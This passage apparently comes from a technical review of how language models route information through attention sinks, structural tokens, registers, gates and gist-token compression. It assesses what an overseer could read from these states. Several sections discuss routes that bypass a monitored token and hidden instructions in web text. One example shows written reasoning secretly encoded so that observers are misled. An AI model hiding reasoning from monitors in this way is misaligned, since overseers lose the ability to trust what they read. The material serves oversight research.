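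To test whether this information affected the rhyme, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and calculated

steering direction = state from edited explanation − state from original explanation.

Adding enough of this direction at the newline alone stopped the model from ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines made little sense. Replacing the newline's hidden state with the one from the edited explanation changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had found the plan, but not in Opus 4.6.

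The edited explanation contained "mouse", so the steering direction may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem because the edit included no number. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers took the explanation at the bracket closing an XML tag, another structural token, and changed "reward" to "penalty". Steering at that token with this edit produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur when they used Claude's public interface.

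Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether other models plan rhymes at the newline. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better at the newline than at the first word of the next line. They then copied the hidden states at one position, across all layers, from a poem with a different rhyme into the original poem. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme.

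| Model | Patch at last word of first line | Patch at newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 27B relied on the newline. In the other models, a probe could read the rhyme at the newline, but the models still relied on the last word of the first line. Probing alone would have suggested a plan at the newline in all three families. The patching test used only five pairs of poems, but a larger steering experiment gave the same pattern for the biggest model in each family.

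In Gemma 27B, information about the rhyme moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Three attention heads at the newline gave 95% to 99% of their attention to the last word, but patching those three together had almost no effect. Patching the five heads with the highest weights changed the rhyme 46% of the time. High attention helped the researchers find candidate heads, but they needed patching to show which combination mattered.

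Other studies also find that models differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the last word could change the rhyme in every model tested, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by strengthening rhyme features at the end of the first line. An auditor would need to test the newline in each model before relying on it.

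### Summaries at punctuation

The idea that models store summaries at punctuation is older than NLAs. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used pairs of phrases such as "John loves parties," and "John hates parties," and measured how far patching reduced the gap between the model's scores for a positive and a negative answer. Patching the whole phrase reduced the gap by 75%. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as patching only the words before them (38%).

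Full stops became more important as the original phrase moved further away. With no irrelevant text after the phrase, patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, it had 1.15 times the effect. This suggests that a summary is most useful when the model needs the information later.

*LLM-Microscope* found that deleting articles, commas and other common function words lowered scores on tests of knowledge and long-text reading, even when the deleted words were irrelevant to the task. Deleting words makes the text less natural, so this is weaker evidence for stored summaries than patching. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* found a contrast between GPT-2 and newer models, which is another reason not to assume every model uses punctuation the same way.

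Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested articles, prepositions and punctuation in small models without chat training. They replaced these tokens with newlines and measured the effect on a later word, then did the same with an equal number of content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more harm than replacing content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Replacing punctuation did more harm than replacing content words at only one distance in Llama 3.2 1B, and at none in OPT or GPT-2. The newlines may have supplied some structure, which could make punctuation seem less important than it is.

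Dangal and Shakya got a more favourable result by adding commas at approximate clause boundaries. For comparison, they inserted random content words elsewhere. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the target word's probability by 0.007, while the content words lowered it by 0.029. In Llama 3.2 3B, the commas improved the target word's rank among possible next tokens. Some of the difference between commas and content words may come from position, since they were inserted in different places.

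Finally, Dangal and Shakya changed the attention scores to favour the existing function tokens. These tokens received 16% to 24% more attention, but none of the four models showed a net gain. In OPT, losses at longer distances offset small improvements at short ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not how much attention they receive. The results fit that view but don't settle it, because the researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens and ran the two Llama models with only two random seeds each.

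## Added registers, learned sinks and gates

The anchors examined so far are tokens that models already use for another purpose. A designer could instead change the model to give it a dedicated place for spare attention or intermediate results. Researchers developed most of these changes to make models more accurate or easier to train, so any benefit for oversight is a side effect that needs separate evidence.

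### Registers and dedicated sink tokens

Register tokens come from image models, which cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) recount how Darcet and colleagues introduced registers in 2023. About 2% of the patches in the image model DINOv2 had unusually large hidden states, mostly in plain background areas. Darcet and colleagues suspected that the model was reusing these patches to process the image as a whole, so they added a few tokens with no image content, called registers, to hold that computation instead. Patches with unusually large hidden states became rarer, the attention maps became smoother, and the model did better at tasks that label each part of an image.

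A dedicated sink token only absorbs attention that a head doesn't need. Fesser and colleagues trained a one-head model to update some tokens and leave others unchanged, and gave it a fixed first token with no content. Tokens that had to stay unchanged put 99.3% of their attention on the first token, while the others put 1.2% there. The first token was useful because it contributed almost nothing. Its contribution had a length of 0.06, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens. When the researchers gave the first token an ordinary token's value vector, the model's error rose from 0.02 to 0.50.

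In a language model with a causal mask, a register at the start of the input, like the BOS token, can't hold any information about the prompt that follows it. It can hold information about the text only if the designer places it after that text or changes the mask.

### A learned sink term and a gate

A designer can also let a head do nothing without adding a token. One way is to add a learned number, b, to the softmax:

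weight of position j = e^(score of j) ÷ (e^b + sum of e^(score) over all available positions).

The weights on the real tokens now add up to less than 1, and the remainder adds nothing to the head's output. This is equivalent to adding a token with a fixed score of b and a value vector of zero. Because b is the same for every query, the head adds almost nothing only when all the real scores are low compared with b. A real sink token's score, by contrast, can vary with the query.

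A gate leaves the softmax alone and shrinks the result:

head output = gate × (weighted average of the value vectors),

gate = sigmoid(learned weights × hidden state of the current token).

A sigmoid keeps each gate between 0 and 1. In the most effective version, every coordinate of each head's output has its own gate.

The earlier worked example shows the difference. Four ordinary tokens have value vectors of length 1, and the existing sink token has a score of 6 and a value vector of length 0.1. All four ordinary tokens score 0 in the first case, and one of them scores 10 in the second. Suppose b is 6, and the gate is 0.05 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

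| Design | Nothing relevant: total weight on ordinary tokens | Nothing relevant: largest possible output | One relevant token: its weight | One relevant token: approximate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink token | 1% | 0.11 | 98% | 0.98 |
| Learned sink term | 1% | 0.01 | 98% | 0.98 |
| Gate, no sink | 100% | 0.05 | Almost 100% | 0.95 |

All three designs let a head contribute little when no token is relevant and more when one is, but their attention maps differ. The gated head still puts 25% of its weight on each of four irrelevant tokens, although the gate blocks almost all of the result. Removing the bright stripe at the first token therefore doesn't make attention weights a reliable guide to what a head contributes. An overseer would also have to account for the gate and the length of the value vectors.

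### What gates change in trained models

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) summarises an influential 2025 experiment by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, and reports its own test on models with about one million parameters. For *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), Kim, Shin and Park trained Pythia-410M with and without gates. The table gives first-token attention and the largest hidden value, both averaged over layers.

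| Model | Type of gate | First-token attention | Largest hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion parameters | Separate for each head | 46.7% → 4.8% | 1,053 → 94 |
| Pythia-410M | Separate for each head | 8.4% → 1.3% | 320 → 67 |
| One million parameters | Separate for each coordinate | 31.6% → 26.1% | 74.9 → 36.2 |

In the smallest models, the gate halved the largest hidden value but had no clear effect on the sink. First-token attention was 5.5 points lower with the gate, but this could easily be chance, since three ungated training runs that differed only in their random seed had values of 46%, 9% and 41%. The gates had also barely learned to close. Their average value was 0.69 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.12 in the 15-billion-parameter model. The result is weak evidence about large models, but it shows that adding a gate doesn't guarantee that it will replace the sink.

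Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that all heads shared. It reduced the massive activations but left first-token attention at 30.1%. A likely reason is that heads need to be inactive at different times. A shared gate can't turn off one head while leaving another on, so individual heads still need a sink.

Even when a gate greatly reduces the attention a structural token receives, that token may remain the strongest sink. Kim and colleagues inserted an end-of-text token a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a text. In the ungated model, this token received 18% to 24% of the measured attention and was the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of cases. In the gated model, it received 4% to 9% but was still the strongest sink in 75% to 99% of cases.

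Gates can also shrink massive activations without changing where they appear. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that alternate ordinary attention with linear attention, a cheaper form that stores earlier text in a memory of fixed size. The largest values peak just before each ordinary attention layer. Adding gates to those layers greatly reduced the peaks, but small ones remained in the same places. Qwen3.5, which has such gates built in, shows the same pattern. In six hybrid models, deleting the four largest coordinates before each ordinary attention layer reduced average benchmark accuracy by 22% to 64% relative to normal.

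### Why attention and activation size can change separately

The model rescales each hidden state before computing attention scores, so a massive activation can shrink a lot without changing the scores much. In the earlier example, rescaling turned two coordinates of 1,000 into about 45. If a change in the model cuts the original values to 200, rescaling divides them by about 4.5 instead of 22, and they become 44. The same two coordinates still dominate the state, so its key can point in nearly the same direction and attract nearly as much attention.

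Attention can also fall for reasons unrelated to these coordinates. A head with its own gate can keep its output small without a sink, however large the hidden state at the first token is. The earlier training experiments, in which researchers suppressed either sinks or massive activations and left the other in place, fit this explanation.

Training provides another way to separate them. When many tokens attend to the first one, the errors in their predictions all send corrections back to its value vector. Kim and colleagues build on a proposal by Chen and Yao that this concentrated pressure leads the model to develop massive activations. With a gate, the correction becomes

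gradient at first token's value vector = sum over later tokens of (attention to first token × gate × error signal).

Suppose 1,000 later tokens each put half their attention on the first token, so their weights on it add up to 500. If every gate is 0.1, the gated weights add up to only 50, and the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of ten even though the attention weights are unchanged. A gate can therefore weaken the pressure that may produce massive activations without removing the sink.

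The measurements fit this account. In Pythia-410M, the gradient at the first token's value vector was 25.4 times the average for other tokens without gates and 5.7 times with them. Kim and colleagues then isolated the gate's effect in a one-billion-parameter Qwen model by recalculating the gradient without the gate while keeping the attention weights and error signals fixed. The gate substantially reduced the gradient in every layer. This confirms the arithmetic in a trained model, but it doesn't prove that gradient pressure causes massive activations, because training with gates also changes much else.

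The same study tested whether gates specifically target the sink. The gates reduced the raw strength of patterns closely aligned with the sink to 4.7% of its original level and that of weakly aligned patterns to 4.4%, so by this measure they weakened both about equally. A difference appeared only after the researchers put every coordinate on the same scale. Closely aligned patterns then kept 74% of their variance, while weakly aligned patterns kept 94.5%.

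### Matching the remedy to the sink's job

A sink can let a head do nothing, or it can broadcast the same update to many tokens. A gate replaces only the first function. Fesser and colleagues designed a "global pathway" for broadcasting, which adds a weighted average of all tokens to each one without passing it through any single position. Registers can take over both functions. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, most register sinks had very short value vectors, as expected if they let heads do nothing, and a smaller group broadcast an update.

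A model may not use a new pathway just because it is available. In a small model trained to broadcast one token's content, one position still received up to 91% of the attention after researchers added a pathway. When they then penalised updates that attention gave to all tokens in common, the maximum fell to 6% with almost no loss of accuracy. Similarly, a model with an added anchor may continue to store the relevant information elsewhere unless training discourages it.

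The researchers also trained four large image models. The table gives the number of each kind of sink per image and the scores of linear probes that label the parts of an image. The scores measure overlap with the correct regions on two datasets, and a perfect score is 1.

| Design | Do-nothing sinks | Broadcast sinks | ADE20K score | VOC12 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.212 | 0.601 |
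| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate and pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The gate eliminated the do-nothing sinks but greatly increased the number of broadcast sinks. Adding the pathway then removed most of the broadcast sinks. The design with the fewest sinks had the worst probe scores, so counting sinks is a poor way to judge whether a model's hidden states are easy to use.

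The comparison is limited because each design had only one training run, and the two with the pathway also started from different settings. The gate's effect on do-nothing sinks also disappears under a stricter definition, because the ordinary model then has almost none to remove. The increase in broadcast sinks holds under both definitions.

### Putting the prompt into the first token

*BOS Summary* takes the opposite approach, keeping the sink and giving it something to carry. As described earlier, Zhu and colleagues let the BOS token attend to the whole prompt at one layer. A causal mask normally adds minus infinity to BOS's scores for all later tokens, which makes their weights zero. Without adding any parameters, the method replaces those entries with 0 at the chosen layer, so that

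BOS attention output = sum over the whole prompt of (weight × value vector).

To check what information BOS had gained, the researchers tried to match the BOS state from each of 500 prompts to the prompt it came from. They compared it with the average hidden state of each prompt's other tokens in the unmodified model. The closest match was correct for up to 68% of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. Accuracy fell in the last layers.

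BOS therefore holds enough information to identify a prompt, but a match could depend on the topic or wording. A probe for harmful intent, for example, would need its own test. The BOS state also stays fixed once the model has read the prompt, so it can't reflect what happens in the reply.

The method also helps with text alone. Across four benchmarks, it raised the average score from 56.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 60.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 68.0% to 70.8% in Gemma 3 12B. Some of Llama's gain only recovers what step-by-step prompting had lost. On reading comprehension, Llama scored 83.3% when asked for a direct answer, 78.6% with step-by-step prompting and 84.0% with the new method. On questions about a conversation, asking for a direct answer worked best. The researchers chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data, so an overseer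 could not assume that one layer would work for all of them.

Making BOS more informative reduced the attention it received by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2 in Llama. Yet Llama had the larger gain over the best competing method, 3.6 points compared with 1.4 for Qwen, so the benefit doesn't simply come from freeing attention for other tokens.

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned three models with the modified mask. On both benchmarks, all three scored 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than with standard fine-tuning, although each comparison used a single random seed. A designer could presumably train BOS to hold information that an overseer needs, but Zhu and colleagues trained it only to help with the answer.

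### Do probes and sparse autoencoders work better?

The clearest improvement in probe scores comes from image models. Fesser and colleagues trained three models of each design and tested linear probes on them. The average ADE20K score rose from 0.166 to 0.187 with registers, 0.186 with a gate and 0.200 with both. On VOC12, the score rose from 0.438 to 0.499 with registers, 0.480 with a gate and 0.522 with both. Accuracy at naming the main object in a picture hardly changed.

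These segmentation probes read only the ordinary patches, so their results are not evidence that the registers themselves are readable. The registers helped by leaving those patches in a better state.

Gates may make language models easier to probe mostly by changing the scale of their hidden states. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next token from each layer of the gated and ungated versions of the one-billion-parameter Qwen model. In layers 8 to 28 of the ungated version, briefly trained probes did worse than giving every possible token the same probability, while probes on the gated version did much better. Most of the gap disappeared when they rescaled each coordinate of the hidden state to a standard size before training. Longer training at a lower learning rate removed nearly all the rest. The ungated model's hidden states contained the information, but massive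 activations made it hard for the probe to learn. An overseer can therefore get most of this benefit from an existing model by rescaling its hidden states.

Massive activations cause a similar problem for sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. If the figure is 99%, an autoencoder that reproduces only that direction explains 99% of the variance and captures nothing else. In general, when the autoencoder reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly,

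unexplained share of the rest ≈ reported unexplained share ÷ (1 − dominant direction's share).

In Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The features that seemed most important were also unreliable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another autoencoder trained from a different random starting point. Each autoencoder had rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features. These features looked important mainly because removing one upset the balance among the others.

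The researchers fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The simpler step of leaving out the first token was enough in Llama 3.1 8B, where it reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share remained at 99.7%. These results suggest that a gate could make sparse autoencoders more reliable by shrinking the outliers, but none of the ten models had gated attention. Even with the fix, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, so outliers aren't the only source of instability.

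Cleaner attention maps may make it easier to trace how a model works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes each token attend to fewer others. In GPT-2, this reduced attention to BOS to almost zero from layer 5 onward, and researchers needed fewer heads to explain how the model copies a sequence. The training made all attention sparser, so the reduction in heads can't be attributed to the loss of the sink alone.

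To study what registers contain, Varma and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on the registers of a small DINOv2 model and on the oversized patches of a version without registers. Features from the registers tended to correspond to objects and other high-level concepts, and those from the patches to texture and background. These labels came partly from another AI model's descriptions of example images.

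The registers were also important to the model. Switching off their five most active features lowered the similarity between the original and altered image representations by 48%, compared with 0.3% for the oversized patches. But switching off the five least active register features lowered it by 47%, which suggests that the concepts assigned to the features don't explain most of the effect. Part of the damage may come from replacing the registers' states with the autoencoder's imperfect copies.

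In another test, Varma and colleagues replaced whole registers with their average state. Replacing one of the four made almost no difference, but replacing two lowered the similarity by about 50%. They conclude that the registers mainly stabilise the model's processing, and that the damage depends on how much stabilising capacity remains, not on which concepts are removed. Even when a register is essential to a model and contains features that people can label, those labels may not explain what the register does.

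## Tokens that later text must read through

Adding a token gives a model a place to store information, but the model can still store it in the surrounding text. A designer can rule this out by changing the attention mask so that the reply can attend to the added token but not to the text before it. Any information the reply uses from that text must then pass through the added token. Researchers developed this design to save memory, because a system can delete the stored keys and values of text that later tokens can't attend to.

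### Two masks

Suppose an input has two text tokens, A and B, followed by an added token, G. The model then writes two reply tokens, R1 and R2. Each row of the table shows which tokens a position can attend to under the ordinary causal mask and under the restricted mask.

| Position | A | B | G | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both masks | – | – | – | – |
| B | Both masks | Both masks | – | – | – |
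| G | Both masks | Both masks | Both masks | – | – |
| R1 | Ordinary only | Ordinary only | Both masks | Both masks | – |
| R2 | Ordinary only | Ordinary only | Both masks | Both masks | Both masks |

The masks differ in only four cells, but those cells remove every route around G. In a model with enough layers, information from the text can reach R1 in these ways:

| Starting point | Ordinary mask | Restricted mask |
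|---|---|---|
| A | A→R1, A→B→R1, A→G→R1, A→B→G→R1 | A→G→R1, A→B→G→R1 |
| B | B→R1, B→G→R1 | B→G→R1 |

R2 has similar routes, some of which also pass through R1. Under the restricted mask, all of them go through G.

Under the ordinary mask, the reply can draw on A and B directly, without going through G. If the text contains a hidden instruction to delete a file, that instruction can affect the reply even when G holds nothing about it, and an overseer who reads only G would miss it. Under the restricted mask, an instruction that is missing from G can't affect the reply, but the overseer can rely on this only if they can read everything that G holds.

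### Gist tokens

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, put a new "gist" token between an instruction, such as "Translate this to French", and the text it applies to. They then trained the model to follow instructions as usual, except that an attention mask kept tokens after the gist token from attending to the instruction. The model could follow an instruction only by storing it at the gist token, so it learned to compress instructions without a separate training objective. In the hand-written test set, one gist token replaced instructions averaging about 26 tokens.

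Three models were trained for comparison. One had a gist token but kept the ordinary mask, another received a single keyword from the instruction, and the third received no instruction. ChatGPT judged each model's replies against those of the ordinary-mask model, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B.

| What the model could use | New instructions similar to the training data | Hand-written instructions |
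|---|---|---|
| One gist token | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| One keyword | 29.3% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 25.4% | 22.2% |

The gist token preserved most of what the model needed but sometimes lost the exact wording. In one example, a different model had to choose a news category from a list that included "Arts & Culture" and answered "Culture".

The ordinary-mask model has the same token in the same place, but nothing in its training requires the token to hold the instruction. An overseer therefore has to know which mask the model uses.

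A single gist token also holds much more than a single hidden state. Later tokens attend to it at every layer, so the system stores a key and a value for it at each layer. In LLaMA-7B, this comes to 32 layers × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers, or about one megabyte. A probe on one layer reads 4,096 numbers and could miss information from another layer that affects the reply.

### Anchors at the ends of sentences

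A short instruction can be compressed into one token, but longer texts need more tokens. In *Anchor-based Large Language Models*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B with a new token, called an anchor token, at the end of every sentence. Words can attend to earlier words in their own sentence and to the anchor tokens of earlier sentences, but not to the words in those sentences.

They tested the model on eight question-answering benchmarks, with an anchor after each of five worked examples. The table gives average accuracy.

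| Model | No examples | Five examples, ordinary mask | Five examples, through anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 65.8% | 69.1% | 52.1% |
| Trained with anchors | 65.1% | 68.5% | 67.5% |

The trained model lost one point of accuracy while storing 99% fewer keys and values for the examples. But the examples had raised its accuracy by only 3.4 points, so the anchors preserved about 70% of their benefit.

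The original model's result shows that it doesn't normally store all the information it uses at the ends of passages. But missing information can't explain all of the drop in performance, because the model did worse than it did with no examples at all. The restricted mask was unfamiliar to the model and probably disrupted its processing.

The position of the anchors mattered more than their number. The trained model's accuracy fell to 57.6% with an anchor after every ten tokens. Fixed spacing cuts across units of meaning, which may explain the drop, but the model had also been trained with anchors at the ends of sentences.

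In this design, an anchor can attend only to its own sentence, but information from earlier sentences can still reach it through that sentence's words. A word in the second sentence can attend to the first anchor, and the second anchor can attend to that word. Pang and colleagues' description of an anchor as collecting information from its own sentence alone is therefore inaccurate, and an overseer who finds evidence of a harmful request in the second anchor can't assume that it came from the second sentence.

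Later designs also control what the added token can attend to. In *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025), each gist token can attend to its own sentence and to all earlier gist tokens. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) tested whether a single transformer layer could learn to store the average of one stretch of text at each gist token. The layer succeeded almost perfectly when the mask limited each gist token to its own stretch, but with the ordinary mask it failed whenever text length varied. Limiting what an added token can attend to may therefore help the model store the intended content there.

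### Separators and the routes around them

Punctuation can serve the same purpose without a new token. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lets each token attend only to the first three tokens of the input, all earlier punctuation and line breaks, and the nearest 256 tokens. When this mask was applied to Llama 3 8B without retraining, accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, from 77.3% to 77.2%, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 65.7% to 64.7%. The model needed less than half the usual stored keys and values.

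Removing the separators and extending the window of nearby tokens to 380 lowered the mathematics score to 71.4%, with about the same memory use. The separators therefore carry something useful, but information can also travel through nearby tokens. A token can attend to others up to 256 positions back, and each of those could do the same in the layer below. Over 32 layers, information can cross thousands of tokens without passing through any separator.

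Line breaks also act as natural separators in code, and *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) found that they made up 78.2% of the points where attention collected in CodeLlama-7B. The paper's method adds a trained anchor for each line of code, because relying on the line breaks alone could lose information held at the other points.

### Compressing a chain of reasoning

*LightThinker* (2025) applies the restricted mask to text that the model itself writes. After each reasoning step, which ends at a blank line, the system inserts seven or nine gist tokens. It then deletes the step's stored keys and values, and the model continues from the gist tokens. The original question stays visible, so only information from the reasoning has to pass through the gist tokens.

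Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LightThinker++*, report average accuracy on four benchmarks. The last row uses the separator method without further training.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All reasoning stays visible | 62.9% | 71.3% |
| Nine gist tokens per step (Qwen) or seven (Llama) | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| One gist token per step | 55.7% | Not given |
| Separators, no retraining | 12.3% | 17.1% |

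Gist tokens reduced the peak number of tokens in memory by 70% in both models. Accuracy barely fell in Qwen but dropped by more than four points in Llama. Making the passage narrower lowered Qwen's accuracy by another seven points. The separator method had worked well on shorter mathematics problems but failed on these long chains of reasoning, where the models' text gradually became incoherent and they often didn't stop writing.

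Compression also changes what an overseer can learn from the written reasoning. On one math problem, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave a wrong final answer. The numbers 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000 all mattered, but the gist tokens seem to have kept only the last two. An overseer could still read 8,000 in the text, though the model no longer had access to it.

### What a narrower passage costs

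In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how performance changes as each gist token replaces more text. They divided long inputs into segments. Tokens could attend to all earlier text in their own segment, but information from previous segments had to pass through gist tokens. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B with the best arrangement they tested, in which gist tokens are spread evenly through the text.

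| Text tokens per gist token | Questions with retrieved documents | Exact recall | Average of seven task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 61.8 | 93.9 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 60.6 | 40.6 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 57.6 | 26.9 | 40.7 |
| 16 | 55.4 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| 32 | 53.1 | 11.9 | 31.0 |

How much compression hurts performance depends heavily on the task. Even when one gist token replaced 32 text tokens, the model could answer many questions about the general content of a document. But exact recall fell by more than half at the mildest compression.

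Compression was especially likely to lose details that didn't fit the document's topic. The researchers inserted a fact about a special food into a document and later asked the model for it. With eight text tokens per gist token, the model recalled 50.7% of these facts when they concerned the document's subject and 35.8% when they concerned an unrelated "Mr. Tree". An instruction hidden in a web page may also be off topic, so compression could sometimes remove it, but it could also remove an unusual exception from a developer's safety rules.

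Deng and colleagues also compared passing the gist tokens' keys and values from every layer to the next segment with passing only their final hidden states. With gist tokens at the end of each segment, passing only the final states lowered the average score by 1.1 to 1.8 points. This method would suit an overseer better, because one vector per gist token would contain everything the next segment receives. However, putting the gist tokens at the end was much less accurate than spreading them evenly through the text. At the mildest compression, the average score was about 30 with tokens at the end and 46.2 with tokens spread out. They considered the final-state method impractical with evenly spread tokens, because the model would have to process each segment in too many separate passes.

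A designer can recover details lost in the gist tokens by letting the model read the original text directly again. *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens* (2026) uses attention to the gist tokens to choose which parts of the text the model rereads. The gist tokens then serve as an index to the text, and information from the text is no longer guaranteed to pass through them.

### A forced passage can still be unreadable

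The restricted mask forces information through the gist token but doesn't determine how it is encoded there. Training rewards any pattern of numbers at that token that helps the later layers, whether or not a person or a simple probe can interpret it.

Deng and colleagues tested what gist tokens contain by training two decoders to reconstruct the original text from them. One was a full Llama 3 8B model and the other had a single transformer layer. The table gives the share of text tokens that each decoder recovered.

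| Text tokens per gist token | Full model | Single layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.3% | 53.9% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 19.3% | 9.6% |
| 32 | 10.0% | 5.1% |

Low recovery could mean that the gist tokens lost the detail, or that they hold it in a form the decoder didn't learn to read in 2,000 training steps. Only the second is a problem for monitoring, because detail that the gist tokens have lost can't reach later segments. The larger decoder recovered some of what the smaller one missed, so the gist tokens still held that detail.

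A large decoder can also fill gaps from its general knowledge of language. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) reduces this problem by using a small decoder trained from scratch on the compressed tokens. It scores the result as

recovered information = 1 − (average prediction loss ÷ loss from uniform guessing over the vocabulary).

Common patterns that the decoder learns during its own training can still raise the score from this formula. To isolate what the compressed tokens contribute, researchers would need to compare the score with that of the same decoder trained without those tokens.

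Even perfect reconstruction would recover only the original text, which an overseer usually already has. It would be more useful to know what the model has inferred from that text, such as whether a request is harmful. A probe or a verbalizer might detect this inference at a gist token, but a reconstruction score doesn't show whether it would.

Training can make the tokens easier to decode while also improving the model's performance. When Deng and colleagues added an objective that rewarded reconstruction by a one-layer decoder, exact recall rose from 40.6 to 62.0 at the mildest compression, and the average score rose by almost four points. Recall rose by only about one point when each gist token replaced 32 text tokens.

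The amount of attention a token receives is again a poor guide to its importance. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that a compressed token can become an attention sink, and that in Pythia models it can receive at least as much attention as BOS. Its causal tests indicated that this concentration of attention was a symptom of the compression and not the cause of the model's worse performance afterward.

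Replacing the vectors with discrete symbols doesn't guarantee readability either. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) compresses text into new symbols called Z-tokens. The same Z-tokens can stand for different text in different contexts, so an overseer couldn't translate them with a fixed dictionary.

### Passages made of ordinary words

A designer could instead require information to pass through ordinary words. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compression, describes the choice between words and vectors as a trade-off between interpretability and compression. One token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 entries can carry at most 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, although a model can't use all of them reliably. The limit on words can be severe, since the keyword in the gist experiment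 worked only slightly better than no instruction. But the researchers chose each keyword with a simple word-frequency formula, and a trained model would probably write a better summary.

If a model writes a summary while attending to the original text, the hidden states at the summary's words can contain information that the words don't express. Later tokens can use that information by attending to those states, even when the original text is hidden from them. To prevent this, the system has to discard the old hidden states and process the summary again from its words alone.

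*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write a limited amount of reasoning and then answer from that reasoning without seeing the question. Training raised accuracy on school mathematics from 19.6% to 57.1%. Across tasks, the method was about 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate than a version without the restriction. Corrupting the reasoning reduced the probability of the answer more than it did in the unrestricted version, which is causal evidence that the restricted model relied more on its written reasoning.

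Readable words can still mislead, as Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *State over Tokens* with a program that computes a sequence of numbers. The program could add 10 to every intermediate result when writing it down, then subtract 10 when reading it back. It would work perfectly, but an observer who took the written numbers at face value would be wrong about every step.

Viteri and colleagues provide some evidence against such a private code in their own models. Other language models could also use the reasoning to reach answers, which they couldn't do if only the original model could decode it. The reasoning could still contain additional information that only the original model can use.

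Zhu and colleagues also moved from gist tokens to written summaries. In their later method, the model summarises each step, and the system normally hides the full version. To recover a detail, the model can issue a command to reopen the step and another to hide it again. In the setting that prioritised accuracy, this method reduced peak memory by 45% and raised average accuracy by 2.4 points. Reopening a step lets the model bypass the summary, but the command leaves a visible record of when it does so.

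### How much of DiffusionGemma's intermediate state is readable?

Some models pass both words and vectors from one stage of computation to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this information a person could read in DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model from Google. The model fills a block of 256 positions, called a canvas, by revising them all together for up to 48 steps.

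Between steps, the model passes on a provisional token and a vector for each position. The vector combines all the tokens that the model is considering there:

vector = sum over the vocabulary of (probability of token × starting vector of token).

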